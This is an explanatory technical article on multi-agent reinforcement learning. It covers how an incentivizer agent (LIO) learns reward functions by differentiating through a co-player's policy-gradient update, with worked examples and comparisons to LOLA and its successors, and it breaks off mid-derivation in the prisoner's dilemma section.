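# Learning incentive functions by differentiating through a co-player's learning update

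## Why is it hard to learn by trial and error when to reward another learner?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn at the same time in a shared environment, each from its own rewards. Some agents can also reward others. An *incentivizer* is an agent that rewards another agent to raise its own return. The *recipient* learns from those rewards as it does from its ordinary ones. Since 2018, researchers have developed methods that use calculus to train the incentivizer. These methods compute how a reward changes the recipient's next learning step and how that change affects the incentivizer's own later rewards. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced the central method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO).

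Differentiating through a co-player's learning update needs justification because a much simpler design is available. Giving a reward could be an ordinary action, like moving left or picking something up, and the incentivizer could learn by trial and error when it is worthwhile. This is hard to learn because of how reinforcement learning assigns credit.

### Policies, returns and learning updates

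A reinforcement-learning agent acts over a series of time steps. At step $t$ it observes the state $s_t$ of its environment, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a number, the reward $r_t$. One run from a starting state to an end is an *episode*, and the record of states, actions and rewards along the way is a *trajectory*. The agent's *policy* $\pi_\theta$ gives a probability for each available action in each state. A set of adjustable numbers $\theta$, usually the weights of a neural network, determines those probabilities. The *return* from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards from then until the episode ends, with a discount factor $\gamma$ (typically a little below 1) that makes later rewards count for less:

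$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Learning means changing $\theta$ so that the expected return goes up. *Policy gradient* methods do this by shifting the parameters towards actions that were followed by higher return. In the simplest version the agent plays an episode and then makes the change

$$\theta' = \theta + \beta \sum_t G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

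where $\beta$ is a learning rate. The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes the action $a_t$ more probable, and $G_t$ scales the step by how well things went afterwards. One such change, computed from one or more episodes, is a *learning update*.

The return in this formula counts only rewards received before the episode ends, and this cutoff will make it hard to learn when to reward another learner. $\theta'$ also depends smoothly on the rewards, so we can use calculus to find how much it changes when one reward changes slightly. The remedy depends on this.

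### Several learners and the Escape Room

With several learners, the setting becomes a game in which the next state and each agent's reward depend on what all the agents do. Each agent updates its own parameters for its own benefit. An agent's *extrinsic return* is the discounted sum of the rewards it gets from the environment. It excludes incentives from other agents, to keep the two sources of reward separate.

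Games of this kind often contain a *social dilemma*, in which each agent gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate. Independent learners tend to do badly in these games because each one learns to increase only its own reward.

Yang and colleagues built a small game, the Escape Room, to isolate the problem. ER($N$, $M$) has $N$ agents, and the door opens only when at least $M$ of them are at the lever, where $M < N$. At each time step, every agent chooses to be at the start, the lever or the door. An agent gets 0 for staying where it is, $+10$ for moving to the door while at least $M$ others are at the lever, and $-1$ for any other move. The episode ends when an agent gets out, or after five time steps.

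Each agent that pulls the lever receives a penalty of 1, even when enough agents pull it. Yang and colleagues include this penalty in their description of the game, and the best joint returns they report, 9 for ER(2, 1) and 8 for ER(3, 2), are correct only if it applies to every puller. Their detailed rules, read literally, would exempt successful pullers, because they penalize movers only when fewer than $M$ agents are at the lever.

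Here is what one agent earns on a single step of ER(2, 1), with both agents beginning at the start position:

| Agent's own move | Other stays | Other goes to lever | Other goes to door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to lever | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Go to door | −1 | +10 | −1 |

Going to the lever is worse than staying, whatever the other agent does. If the other agent pulls the lever with probability $p$, going to the door gives an average reward of $10p - (1-p) = 11p - 1$, which is better than staying when $p$ is above 1/11.

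Two agents that begin by choosing at random each pull the lever a third of the time, so going to the door initially has an expected reward of about 2.7. Both agents' updates therefore favour the door over the lever, and $p$ falls. Once $p$ drops below 1/11, the door has a negative expected reward too, and doing nothing is best. This fits the outcomes that Yang and colleagues report for independent policy-gradient agents. The agents either stay at the start or go greedily for the door, and their collective return is negative.

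An asymmetric version of the game fixes the roles in advance. Agent A1 can reach only the door, A2 can reach only the lever, and A1 receives a penalty on every step that A2 doesn't pull the lever. A2 cannot earn a positive extrinsic reward, so it learns to stand still, and A1 keeps receiving the penalty.

The Escape Room differs slightly from the textbook social dilemma because cooperation alone doesn't benefit everyone. The agent who pulls the lever ends up with −1, which is worse than the 0 it would get if neither agent moved. But if the agent at the door gives it a reward of between 1 and 10, both do better than if neither had moved. Two people who could make a deal would find this solution quickly.

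### What goes wrong with a give-reward action

Suppose A1 has a *give-reward action*, an ordinary action that sends +2 to A2 and that A1 learns to use by standard reinforcement learning. Suppose also that A1 sees A2's choice before acting, so it can reward A2 for choosing the lever and for nothing else, and that giving the reward lowers A1's own reward by the same 2, as it does for the agents of this kind that Yang and colleagues trained for comparison.

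1. In some early episode A2, still exploring, happens to go to the lever. A1 goes to the door and also pays. A2 collects −1 + 2 = +1, and A1 collects 10 − 2 = 8.
2. Both agents update. For A2 the lever was followed by a return of +1, where staying would have brought 0, so the lever becomes more probable. The payment has worked.
3. A1's update credits "go to the door and pay" with a return of 8. In other early episodes A2 also wandered to the lever and A1 went to the door without paying, for a return of 10. On the evidence inside the episodes, paying is a waste of 2.
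4. Over the following episodes A2 pulls the lever more often and A1 escapes more often. These returns are the real yield of the earlier payment. But the policy-gradient formula multiplies them by the log-probabilities of the actions A1 took in the *later* episodes. The payment in the first episode gets no share.

So the learning rule counts the full cost of a payment and none of its benefit. A2 was already at the lever when the payment arrived, so the payment could not change what A2 had done. It could only change what A2 would do after learning, usually after many updates, and by then A1's return for that episode had already been calculated.

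Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same argument to a central planner that gives incentives to a population of agents to raise their total welfare. The planner's reward in any given episode contains no information about the effect of the incentives it gave during that episode, so it can learn only "by serendipity". An incentive in one episode has to change the agents' behaviour, the change has to bring the planner a good return in a later episode, and the planner has to happen to give the same incentive again in that later episode. The repeated incentive is then credited with the effect of the first. Yang and colleagues saw give-reward agents solve the Escape Room in some runs in 2020, so the argument shows that learning this way is unreliable rather than impossible.

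One fix is to lengthen A1's horizon. If each of A1's episodes spanned many of A2's, the return that A1 optimises would include the benefit of rewarding A2. But A1 would then get only one, much-delayed score for a long stretch of play, and would have to work out which of the many rewards it gave A2 contributed to that score. A2 would also have to learn quickly, or A1's episodes would become unmanageably long.

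The Escape Room adds a second obstacle, because a payment for pulling the lever has to exceed 1 before pulling beats staying put. Below that threshold, the recipient settles on doing nothing, nobody gets the +10, and a payer who learns from outcomes cannot tell a payment of 0.5 from no payment. The case against give-reward actions is strongest where cooperation is all or nothing, as it is here. The 2022 paper also tests a simulated economy in which agents gather materials, trade and build houses while a planner sets their taxes. Agents there earn something at any tax rate, so the planner always gets some signal, though one episode late. The paper gives this as the reason ordinary reinforcement learning fell less far behind there than in the Escape Room.

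### Differentiating through the recipient's update

A1 can instead use what it knows about how A2 learns. If A1 has the formula for A2's learning update, or a decent estimate of it, it can compute how a slightly larger reward for pulling the lever would change A2's parameters in the next update, and how that change would affect A1's own extrinsic return. A1 multiplies these two sensitivities to work out whether to raise or lower the reward, and by how much. The product is a *meta-gradient*, the derivative of an outcome measured after a learning update with respect to something that influenced the update. A1 uses it to adjust its *incentive function*, a learned function from what it observes, including the other agents' actions, to the rewards it gives them.

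The threshold does less harm here. With the same payment of 0.5, pulling the lever returns −0.5 instead of −1 in A2's next update, so the probability of pulling it falls less than it would without the payment. The difference is small, and A2 still ends up standing still if nothing else changes, but the derivative reflects the difference and points towards a larger payment. A2 does have to try the lever now and then, because otherwise there is no lever-pulling to reward and neither approach works.

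The calculation draws on two older ideas, both from work on single agents.

The reward an agent learns from need not be the score used to judge it. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) called this separate score fitness, and defined an *optimal reward function* as the one that leads a given learning agent to the highest expected fitness over some range of environments. In one of their experiments, an agent lived for 75,000 time steps in a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. It could not eat while thirsty. It gained a point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry, but no direct credit for drinking. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best reward based on fitness alone also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered too, because rewards that made quenching thirst too attractive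 kept the agent from eating.

Trying every candidate is hopeless for a reward function with thousands of parameters. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, replaced the search with a gradient. Their agent learns from the sum of the extrinsic reward and an extra "intrinsic" reward, which it generates itself with parameters $\eta$. After each policy update from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, the agent adjusts $\eta$ to increase the extrinsic return $J^{ex}$ alone, using the chain rule:

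$$\nabla_\eta J^{ex} = \nabla_{\theta'} J^{ex} \; \nabla_\eta \theta'.$$

The last factor measures how the reward parameters affect the updated policy, and the one before it measures how the updated policy affects extrinsic return. A1 needs the same two sensitivities, except that here a single agent both gives and receives the reward. The learned rewards improved performance in most but not all cases on Atari games and simulated robot-control tasks.

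The other idea concerns which data to use to measure the result. Zheng and colleagues observe that their formula strictly requires a fresh episode, played with the updated policy. To save data, they reuse the old episode and reweight it to correct for the mismatch. *Online cross-validation* instead evaluates a parameter on data that come after the update it influenced. The principle goes back to Richard Sutton's 1992 algorithm, which tunes the step sizes of a simple linear predictor while the predictor is learning. Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024) describe the algorithm in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* as having two levels. A base level learns the predictor's weights and a meta level learns a separate step size for each weight, both to reduce the same prediction error. A step size grows when successive corrections to its weight have the same sign, and shrinks when they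 alternate. In a test with 20 weights, the correct values of 15 were fixed and those of the other five kept flipping sign. The algorithm learned small steps for the fixed weights and kept large ones for the flipping weights.

Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018) applied the principle to reinforcement learning in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent updates its policy on one sample of experience, measures how the new policy performs on the next sample, and differentiates that performance with respect to settings used in the update, such as the discount factor.

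This ordering is almost required for incentives, because a reward has no measurable effect on the recipient's behaviour until the recipient has learned from it. The effect shows up in a new episode, called the *validation trajectory*. Yang and colleagues (2022) insist that the updated policies must generate this trajectory, and they note that earlier single-agent work had not followed this rule.

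An incentivizer has to differentiate through another agent's learning update, whereas an agent that tunes its own rewards or discount factor differentiates through its own update, whose parameters it can look up.

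## How does an agent compute what its rewards will do to another agent's next update?

Yang and colleagues first assume that the incentivizer knows the recipient's policy parameters and the formula the recipient uses to update them. They later let the incentivizer estimate the parameters from the recipient's behaviour, but the calculation stays the same.

An LIO agent has two parts that learn separately. Its policy chooses ordinary actions and learns by policy gradient from all the reward the agent receives, including incentives. Its incentive function is another neural network, which outputs a reward for each of the other agents. These rewards lie between 0 and a ceiling, which Yang and colleagues set at 2 in the Escape Room and 3 in the prisoner's dilemma so that an incentive could outweigh what a recipient loses by cooperating. Agents therefore can't fine each other or reward themselves.

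In most of the experiments, every agent both gives and receives rewards. The equations are easier to read with two agents, A1 giving and A2 receiving. With more agents, the equations have one more term of the same kind for each additional recipient.

### One round of training

A round of LIO goes like this:

1. The agents play an episode with their current policies. At each step, A2 gets its extrinsic reward plus whatever A1's incentive function gives it.
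2. A2 updates its policy from that episode, using the sum of the two. A1 updates its own policy too, from its own rewards.
3. The agents play a new episode, the validation trajectory, with the updated policies.
4. A1 adjusts its incentive function to raise the extrinsic return it gets in the validation trajectory, less a charge for the rewards it gave in step 1.

The next round begins with the new policies and the new incentive function. Each round takes two episodes, and the policies learn only from the one in step 1.

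A2's update is the ordinary policy-gradient formula, with incentives added to the return:

$$\theta_2' = \theta_2 + \beta \sum_t \nabla_{\theta_2} \log \pi_{\theta_2}(a_{2,t} \mid o_{2,t}) \; G_{2,t}(\eta)$$

$$G_{2,t}(\eta) = \sum_{l \ge t} \gamma^{\,l-t} \left[ r_{2,l} + r_\eta(o_{1,l}, a_{2,l}) \right]$$

Subscripts 1 and 2 mark the agents, $o$ is an observation, and $r_{2,l}$ is A2's extrinsic reward at step $l$. The other symbols mean what they did for a single learner. The new term is $r_\eta(o_{1,l}, a_{2,l})$, the reward that A1 gives A2 after observing $o_{1,l}$ and seeing A2 choose $a_{2,l}$. The symbol $\eta$ denotes the trainable parameters of A1's incentive network.

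The recipient can also use other update rules. In Cleanup, a game in which agents must clear waste from a river before apples will grow, Yang and colleagues gave the agents an actor-critic rule, which replaces most of the return with a learned estimate of future reward. The incentive still enters the formula as part of the reward.

A1 chooses $\eta$ to maximise

$$J_1(\theta_2') - \alpha L(\eta), \qquad J_1(\theta_2') = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r'_{1,t}\Big].$$

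$J_1$ is A1's expected extrinsic return in the validation trajectory, and the prime on $r'_{1,t}$ marks a reward from that trajectory. $L(\eta)$ is the sum of the rewards that A1 gave in step 1, and the *incentive cost coefficient* $\alpha$ is the weight on that sum. Incentives that A1 receives from others don't count towards $J_1$, because A1's policy has already learned from them.

### The two sensitivities

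The parameters $\eta$ appear nowhere in A1's extrinsic reward. They can change it only by changing A2's new policy, so the derivative has to go through $\theta_2'$:

$$\nabla_\eta J_1 = \left(\nabla_\eta \theta_2'\right)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta_2'} J_1 .$$

The factor $\nabla_\eta \theta_2'$ measures how A2's new parameters respond to a small change in the incentive function. It follows directly from A2's update rule, in which only the return depends on $\eta$:

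$$\nabla_\eta \theta_2' = \beta \sum_t \nabla_{\theta_2} \log \pi_{\theta_2}(a_{2,t} \mid o_{2,t}) \left(\nabla_\eta G_{2,t}\right)^{\top}.$$

The factor $\nabla_{\theta_2'} J_1$ measures how A1's extrinsic return responds to a small change in A2's new policy. A1 estimates it from the validation trajectory:

$$\nabla_{\theta_2'} J_1 \approx \sum_t \nabla_{\theta_2'} \log \pi_{\theta_2'}(a'_{2,t} \mid o'_{2,t}) \; G'_{1,t},$$

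where $G'_{1,t}$ is the extrinsic return A1 collected from step $t$ of that trajectory onwards. This is a policy gradient with the roles crossed, since it pairs A2's actions with A1's return. It points in the direction in which A1 would push A2's parameters if it could edit them directly.

A1 can't edit them, but it can pay. Multiplying the two factors and regrouping shows how the payments get their credit:

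$$\nabla_\eta J_1 = \beta \sum_t \left[ \nabla_{\theta_2'} J_1 \cdot \nabla_{\theta_2} \log \pi_{\theta_2}(a_{2,t} \mid o_{2,t}) \right] \nabla_\eta G_{2,t} .$$

The bracketed term is a single number for each step of the original episode. It is positive if making A2's action at that step more probable would also raise A1's return. The gradient raises A2's reward for that action when the number is positive and lowers it when the number is negative. An agent that rewards others through a give-reward action misses this credit.

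The calculation covers only one update. A1's earlier incentives partly shaped A2's old parameters $\theta_2$, but the derivative treats those parameters as constants. The calculation also leaves out an incentive's influence on later updates, although some of LIO's successors account for several updates ahead.

### Why the update has to stay in the computation graph

The matrix $\nabla_\eta \theta_2'$ has a row for every parameter of A2's policy and a column for every parameter of A1's incentive function. In the Escape Room, the policy network has hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and the incentive network has hidden layers of 64 and 16. The weights between hidden layers alone number 2,048 in the policy and 1,024 in the incentive function, and they account for over two million matrix entries.

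Yang and colleagues avoid writing the matrix out by using automatic differentiation. As a program runs, a software library such as TensorFlow records which operation produced each number. The record is the *computation graph*, and the library applies the chain rule backwards through it. The programmer then only has to supply a quantity with the right derivative. For LIO this is the *surrogate loss*

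$$\text{Loss}(\eta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_{\theta_2'}(a'_{2,t} \mid o'_{2,t}) \; G'_{1,t}.$$

This loss is used only for its gradient with respect to $\eta$, which estimates $-\nabla_\eta J_1$, so minimising the loss raises A1's expected extrinsic return.

The right-hand side doesn't contain $\eta$ explicitly. The actions, observations and returns from the validation trajectory are recorded data, so their derivatives with respect to $\eta$ are zero. Only $\theta_2'$ depends on $\eta$, and the program can differentiate through that dependence only if it keeps $\theta_2'$ as an expression (the old parameters plus a step containing $r_\eta$) and not just as a list of numbers.

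Ordinary training code tends to remove this dependence. It treats the return in a policy-gradient update as a constant, and it overwrites the old weights with the new ones after the update. Either practice is enough to disconnect $\eta$ from the loss. The mistake is easy to miss because the program still runs and the loss has the same value. But the derivative of the loss with respect to $\eta$ is now zero, so only the cost term still trains the incentive function, and the incentives shrink to zero.

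A cut of this kind can also remove only part of a derivative. *DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) showed that surrogate losses, which are standard in reinforcement learning, can give wrong derivatives when differentiated more than once, because they treat sampled costs as constants. In one toy problem, the true second derivative is −4, but the usual method gives −2. LIO's equations avoid this problem. The incentive parameters change the rewards in the original episode but not the probabilities of its actions, so differentiating those rewards once is enough.

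### Who pays for the incentives

For a single recipient, the cost term is

$$L(\eta) = \sum_t \gamma^t \left| r_\eta(o_{1,t}, a_{2,t}) \right|,$$

summed over the original episode, in which A1 gave the rewards. Yang and colleagues use absolute values and not squares so that the cost has the same units as extrinsic reward.

The cost of giving rewards counts toward the objective that trains the incentive function, not the reward that trains the policy. Suppose A1 walks to the door and its incentive function rewards A2 for pulling the lever. If the cost were subtracted from the reward that trains A1's policy, the policy would learn to undervalue walking to the door, even though the walk had nothing to do with the cost. With a give-reward action, the policy itself chooses to give the reward, so the cost is subtracted from the policy's reward.

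As a result, the rewards A1 gives A2 are never subtracted from A1's environment reward. The penalty for giving them appears only in the objective for $\eta$, where the experimenter can make it as small as they like by lowering $\alpha$. With the coefficient of $10^{-4}$ that Yang and colleagues chose for Cleanup, giving a reward of 2 adds a penalty of 0.0002.

In other designs, the giver loses the reward it gives away. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) uses zero-sum gifting, in which each agent gives away a fraction of its own reward, so the group's total reward stays constant. *D3C* (2020), which presents a rival method, describes LIO's penalty as a way to keep the budget approximately balanced. That description overstates the penalty's effect at $\alpha = 10^{-4}$, because an incentivizer can then keep giving rewards for cooperation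 that it could not sustain if they came out of its own reward.

Yang and colleagues found that the method is sensitive to $\alpha$. The cost pushes incentives towards zero from the start of training, whereas the benefit appears only after both agents have had time to learn. If $\alpha$ is too large, the incentives reach zero before either agent has learned what they do, and they stay there. If $\alpha = 0$, nothing discourages A1 from giving rewards that serve no purpose. They suggest that adapting $\alpha$ during training might help, but leave this for future work.

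Yang and colleagues' account of which cost coefficients worked is a little hard to follow, because they recommend $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-4}$ but list settings of 0 for the prisoner's dilemma, $10^{-4}$ for Cleanup and 1 for the Escape Room. The coefficient of 1 doesn't give the cost full weight, because in the Escape Room the cost has its own copy of Adam, an optimizer that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. Multiplying the cost by a constant therefore makes almost no difference. Its weight depends instead on Adam's learning rate, which was $10^{-4}$ for the cost and $10^{-3}$ for the benefit. One of the paper's conference reviewers asked for a systematic study of how different coefficients affect the incentives and the collective return, but the published version doesn't contain one.

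### A lever, with numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how the gain and the cost compare. A2 either pulls a lever or doesn't, and the episode ends. Pulling gives A2 a reward of −1, and A1 offers it an additional 0.5 for doing so. A1 receives 10 if A2 pulls and nothing otherwise. A2's policy has a single parameter $\theta$, and the probability of pulling is the sigmoid $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$. Currently $p = 0.2$, so $\theta = \ln(0.2/0.8) \approx -1.386$.

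Write $\eta$ for the incentive itself. A2's expected return is $p(\eta - 1)$. The derivative of $p$ with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$, so A2's gradient is

$$p(1-p)(\eta - 1) = 0.2 \times 0.8 \times (-0.5) = -0.08.$$

With a step size of 1, the new parameter is $\theta' = -1.386 - 0.08 = -1.466$, and the new probability of pulling is $p' \approx 0.188$. A2 pulls less often than before the update, but without an incentive the probability would have dropped further, to 0.176.

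The sensitivity of A2's new parameter to the incentive is the step size times $p(1-p)$, which is 0.16. The sensitivity of A1's return to A2's new parameter is $10\,p'(1-p') = 10 \times 0.1875 \times 0.8125 \approx 1.523$. Their product is

$$0.16 \times 1.523 \approx 0.244,$$

so A1 gains about 0.244 per unit of incentive. A1 pays only when A2 pulls the lever, which happens a fifth of the time, so an extra unit of incentive costs 0.2 on average. At full cost ($\alpha = 1$) the net derivative is $0.244 - 0.2 = 0.044$, and A1 raises its offer.

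Now let A2 learn ten times more slowly and leave everything else alone.

| A2's step size | New probability of pulling | Gain per unit of incentive | Cost per unit at $\alpha = 1$ | What A1 does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.188 | 0.244 | 0.2 | Raises the incentive |
| 0.1 | 0.199 | 0.025 | 0.2 | Lowers the incentive |

With the smaller step, each unit of incentive moves A2's parameter by only 0.016, and the gain falls to about $0.016 \times 1.592 \approx 0.025$. A1 still benefits as much when A2 pulls the lever, and A2 can still learn to pull it. But A1 compares the full incentive it gives with the benefit from one update, and when A2 learns slowly, that benefit is spread over many updates.

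A smaller cost coefficient compensates for this. At a step size of 0.1, A1 raises the incentive if $\alpha$ is below about 0.13. At a step size of $10^{-4}$, which Yang and colleagues used for the policies of their LIO agents in the Escape Room and Cleanup, the threshold in this toy game would be about 0.00013. Real policies have many parameters and real episodes have several steps, so this figure doesn't apply to them directly. But it suggests why such small coefficients might be necessary, and why the right value could depend on how fast the recipient learns.

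The example also makes the method look better than it is by using A2's average update. Suppose A2 learns from single episodes instead. In 80 out of 100 episodes it doesn't pull, so A1 pays nothing for pulling and the derivative is zero. In the other 20 it pulls, and a full step of size 1 then lowers its probability of pulling to 0.144. A1 learns about the benefit only if A2 pulls again in the validation trajectory, which happens in about 3 of every 100 pairs of episodes, while the cost shows up in all 20 episodes in which A2 first pulls. The average gain is now 0.197 per unit, slightly below the cost of 0.2, so A1 would on average lower its offer after all.

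Yang and colleagues make every agent take some random actions because informative episodes are scarce. In the two-agent Escape Room, the share of purely random choices falls from a half to a tenth.

### LOLA: shaping a learner through ordinary actions

A1 can also influence A2's learning without giving it incentives, as long as A2's reward depends on what A1 does. *Opponent shaping* means acting to influence how another agent learns, for one's own benefit. The term covers LIO but comes from an older method, LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. An "opponent" here is any other agent, including one worth cooperating with.

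The prisoner's dilemma shows how one player's actions can serve as incentives for another. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Foerster and colleagues' version, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Defecting is always better in a single round. But if the game repeats, A1 can adopt a policy of cooperating only if A2 cooperated in the previous round. A2's cooperation then leads A1 to cooperate in the next round, which turns A2's policy gradient towards cooperation.

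To find such policies, a LOLA agent asks what its return would be after the opponent's next update. Let $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ and $V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ be the two agents' expected returns, given the parameters of both policies. An ordinary learner adjusts $\theta_1$ to increase $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$. A LOLA agent increases

$$V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2), \qquad \Delta\theta_2 = \beta \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2),$$

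where $\Delta\theta_2$ is the step that A2 would take if it were an ordinary learner with step size $\beta$. For a small step, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2) \approx V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2) + (\Delta\theta_2)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta_2} V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2).$$

Foerster and colleagues differentiate this with respect to $\theta_1$ and arrive at the learning rule

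$$\theta_1' = \theta_1 + \delta \left[ \nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 + \beta \left(\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1\right)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta_1} \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2 \right],$$

with $\delta$ as A1's own step size. The term $\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1$ is A1's usual policy gradient. The rest is the shaping term. Its mixed derivative $\nabla_{\theta_1} \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$ measures how a change in A1's policy would turn the direction of A2's learning, and $\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$ measures how much A2's policy matters to A1.

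This is the same chain rule as LIO's, applied to a different set of parameters. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) proves a general version, in which the gradient of any such objective splits into a direct term and a shaping term that runs through the opponent's update. LOLA's direct term is its ordinary policy gradient. In LIO, the incentive parameters affect the objective directly only through the cost of giving incentives.

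The rule worked in small games. In 50 runs of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with exact derivatives, pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move) with a probability of 81% and averaged −1.06 per round. Pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98, almost the worst symmetric outcome. When derivatives were estimated from sampled episodes, LOLA's results fell to 66% and −1.17. When a LOLA agent was paired with an ordinary learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the ordinary learner −1.54, which was still better than ordinary learners did with each other.

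#### Separate parameters

In LOLA, the same parameters determine how A1 plays and how it shapes A2, so A1 may have to play worse now to influence what A2 learns. An LIO agent can keep playing its best policy and shape A2 through the rewards it gives.

LOLA also depends on A1's ordinary actions affecting A2's reward. In the asymmetric Escape Room, A2 loses 1 reward for moving to the lever whatever A1 does, so A1 cannot influence A2's reward in a single step. The mixed derivative and the shaping term are therefore both zero. Yang and colleagues had to add give-reward actions to LOLA to make a comparison possible.

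#### The mixed derivatives

Applying the product rule to the Taylor expansion produces another mixed derivative, $\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$, which measures how the effect of A2's policy on A1's return changes as A1's own policy changes. Foerster and colleagues dropped this term to focus on the direction of A2's learning, but Yang and colleagues point out that it is not zero in general. The corresponding term in LIO is zero because A1's extrinsic return doesn't depend directly on its incentive parameters.

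The derivative that LOLA keeps is hard to estimate because A1's policy influences A2's update by changing which episodes occur. A sampled estimate therefore has to account for the probabilities of both agents' actions at once. Foerster and colleagues used batches of 4,000 episodes. In LIO, an incentive enters A2's update as a plain reward, so the method needs only first derivatives.

#### Measuring after the update

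LOLA differentiates through a step that A2 hasn't taken yet, and A2's real step may be different. LIO waits for the real one.

To test whether waiting for a fresh episode helps, Yang and colleagues built a variant of LIO that uses a single episode for both updates and reweights it to stand in for the validation trajectory. In the asymmetric Escape Room, A1 earned clearly less with this variant, results varied more between runs, and A1 gave A2 more reward than necessary. The test supports playing a fresh episode, but it is weaker evidence about LOLA because the reweighting may have caused some of the worse results.

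According to *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), LOLA's main limitations are that it assumes a known learning rule, relies on noisy higher-order derivatives, and considers only immediate effects on the opponent's update. LIO removes the higher-order derivatives, but it still needs the learning rule and accounts for only one update.

### How LOLA's successors changed it

Several later papers keep the anticipated update but correct how LOLA uses it. In *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) describe two riders who face opposite ways on a tandem and choose forces $x$ and $y$. Each wants the forces to cancel but would prefer to pedal forwards, so their losses are $(x+y)^2 - 2x$ and $(x+y)^2 - 2y$. Ordinary learners can settle anywhere on the line $x + y = 1$. LOLA riders each push harder, expecting the other to give way, and both end up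 worse off. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant". With a step size of 0.1 and the dropped term restored, the update formula settles at $x + y = 4/3$. Their method, SOS, weakens the shaping term when it conflicts with a more stable update. SOS matched LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma, and they proved that it converges locally to stable fixed points.

Part of the trouble seemed to be that LOLA agents assume each other to be ordinary learners. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of update rules that correctly anticipate each other. These converged over a wider range of assumed learning rates and came close to the best total payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, though without finding tit-for-tat. But Willi and colleagues also proved that correct anticipation doesn't by itself preserve the stable points that LOLA misses, so the mistaken assumption was only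 part of the explanation. It affects LIO agents less, because an LIO agent's policy really is an ordinary learner and only the changes in its incentive function go unmodelled.

LOLA's result can also depend on how a policy is parameterized. Two neural networks with different weights can behave identically, yet LOLA may update them into policies that behave very differently. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found that LOLA with neural-network policies often ended in unconditional defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Their version, POLA, limits how much each update changes the agent's behaviour, whereas LOLA in effect limits how much it changes the weights. POLA learned to reciprocate more reliably than LOLA.

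More recent methods avoid the imagined parameter update. *LOQA* (2024) assumes that the opponent favours actions with higher estimated long-term value, and differentiates through those values. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) reduces shaping to a product of *advantages*. An advantage measures how much better an action turned out than the agent's average from that state. A1 becomes more likely to repeat actions that came with a positive advantage for A2 if A1 has done well so far, and less likely if A1 has done badly. The paper shows that the shaping terms in LOLA and LOQA also have this form, though LOLA's do so only under a restrictive assumption about the policy's parameters. The product needs no second derivatives, so it takes little enough computation to use with large models. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025)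 uses it to train language models in social dilemmas.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) also avoids higher derivatives, and obtains an unbiased gradient that accounts for the other agents learning from noisy trials. Sane and colleagues keep the differentiation but apply it to the other players' beliefs. In games with hidden roles, their agent computes how its actions will change what the other players believe about its role. Those beliefs follow Bayes' rule and take only a few numbers to describe, whereas a neural-network policy has thousands of parameters.

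## What does the method do in the prisoner's dilemma?

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is simple enough that LIO's updates can be written out exactly. Yang and colleagues used it to prove that two LIO agents end up cooperating. They took their payoffs from Foerster and colleagues, who had used them for LOLA. Each cell gives A1's reward, then A2's:

| | A2 cooperates | A2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| A1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
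| A1 defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

With these numbers, cooperating always lowers the cooperator's reward by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. If A1 switches from defecting to cooperating, its reward falls from 0 to −1 or from −2 to −3. If A2 makes the same switch, A1's reward rises from −3 to −1 or from −2 to 0. A2 therefore needs an incentive of more than 1 to make cooperating worthwhile, and A1 gains 2 when A2 cooperates, so any incentive between 1 and 2 leaves both better off.

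### The proof

In the version of the game used for the proof, the players have no memory of earlier rounds. A2's whole policy is one number, $p_2$, its probability of cooperating. A1 gives A2 a reward of $\eta_C$ whenever A2 cooperates and $\eta_D$ whenever it defects. In each round A2 can expect

$$-2 + 2p_1 - p_2 + p_2\,\eta_C + (1-p_2)\,\eta_D .$$

The game never ends, so A2's expected return is this amount divided by $1-\gamma$. Differentiating with respect to $p_2$ gives A2's learning update, with step size $\beta$:

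$$p_2' = p_2 + \frac{\beta}{1-\gamma}\left(\eta_C - \eta_D - 1\right).$$

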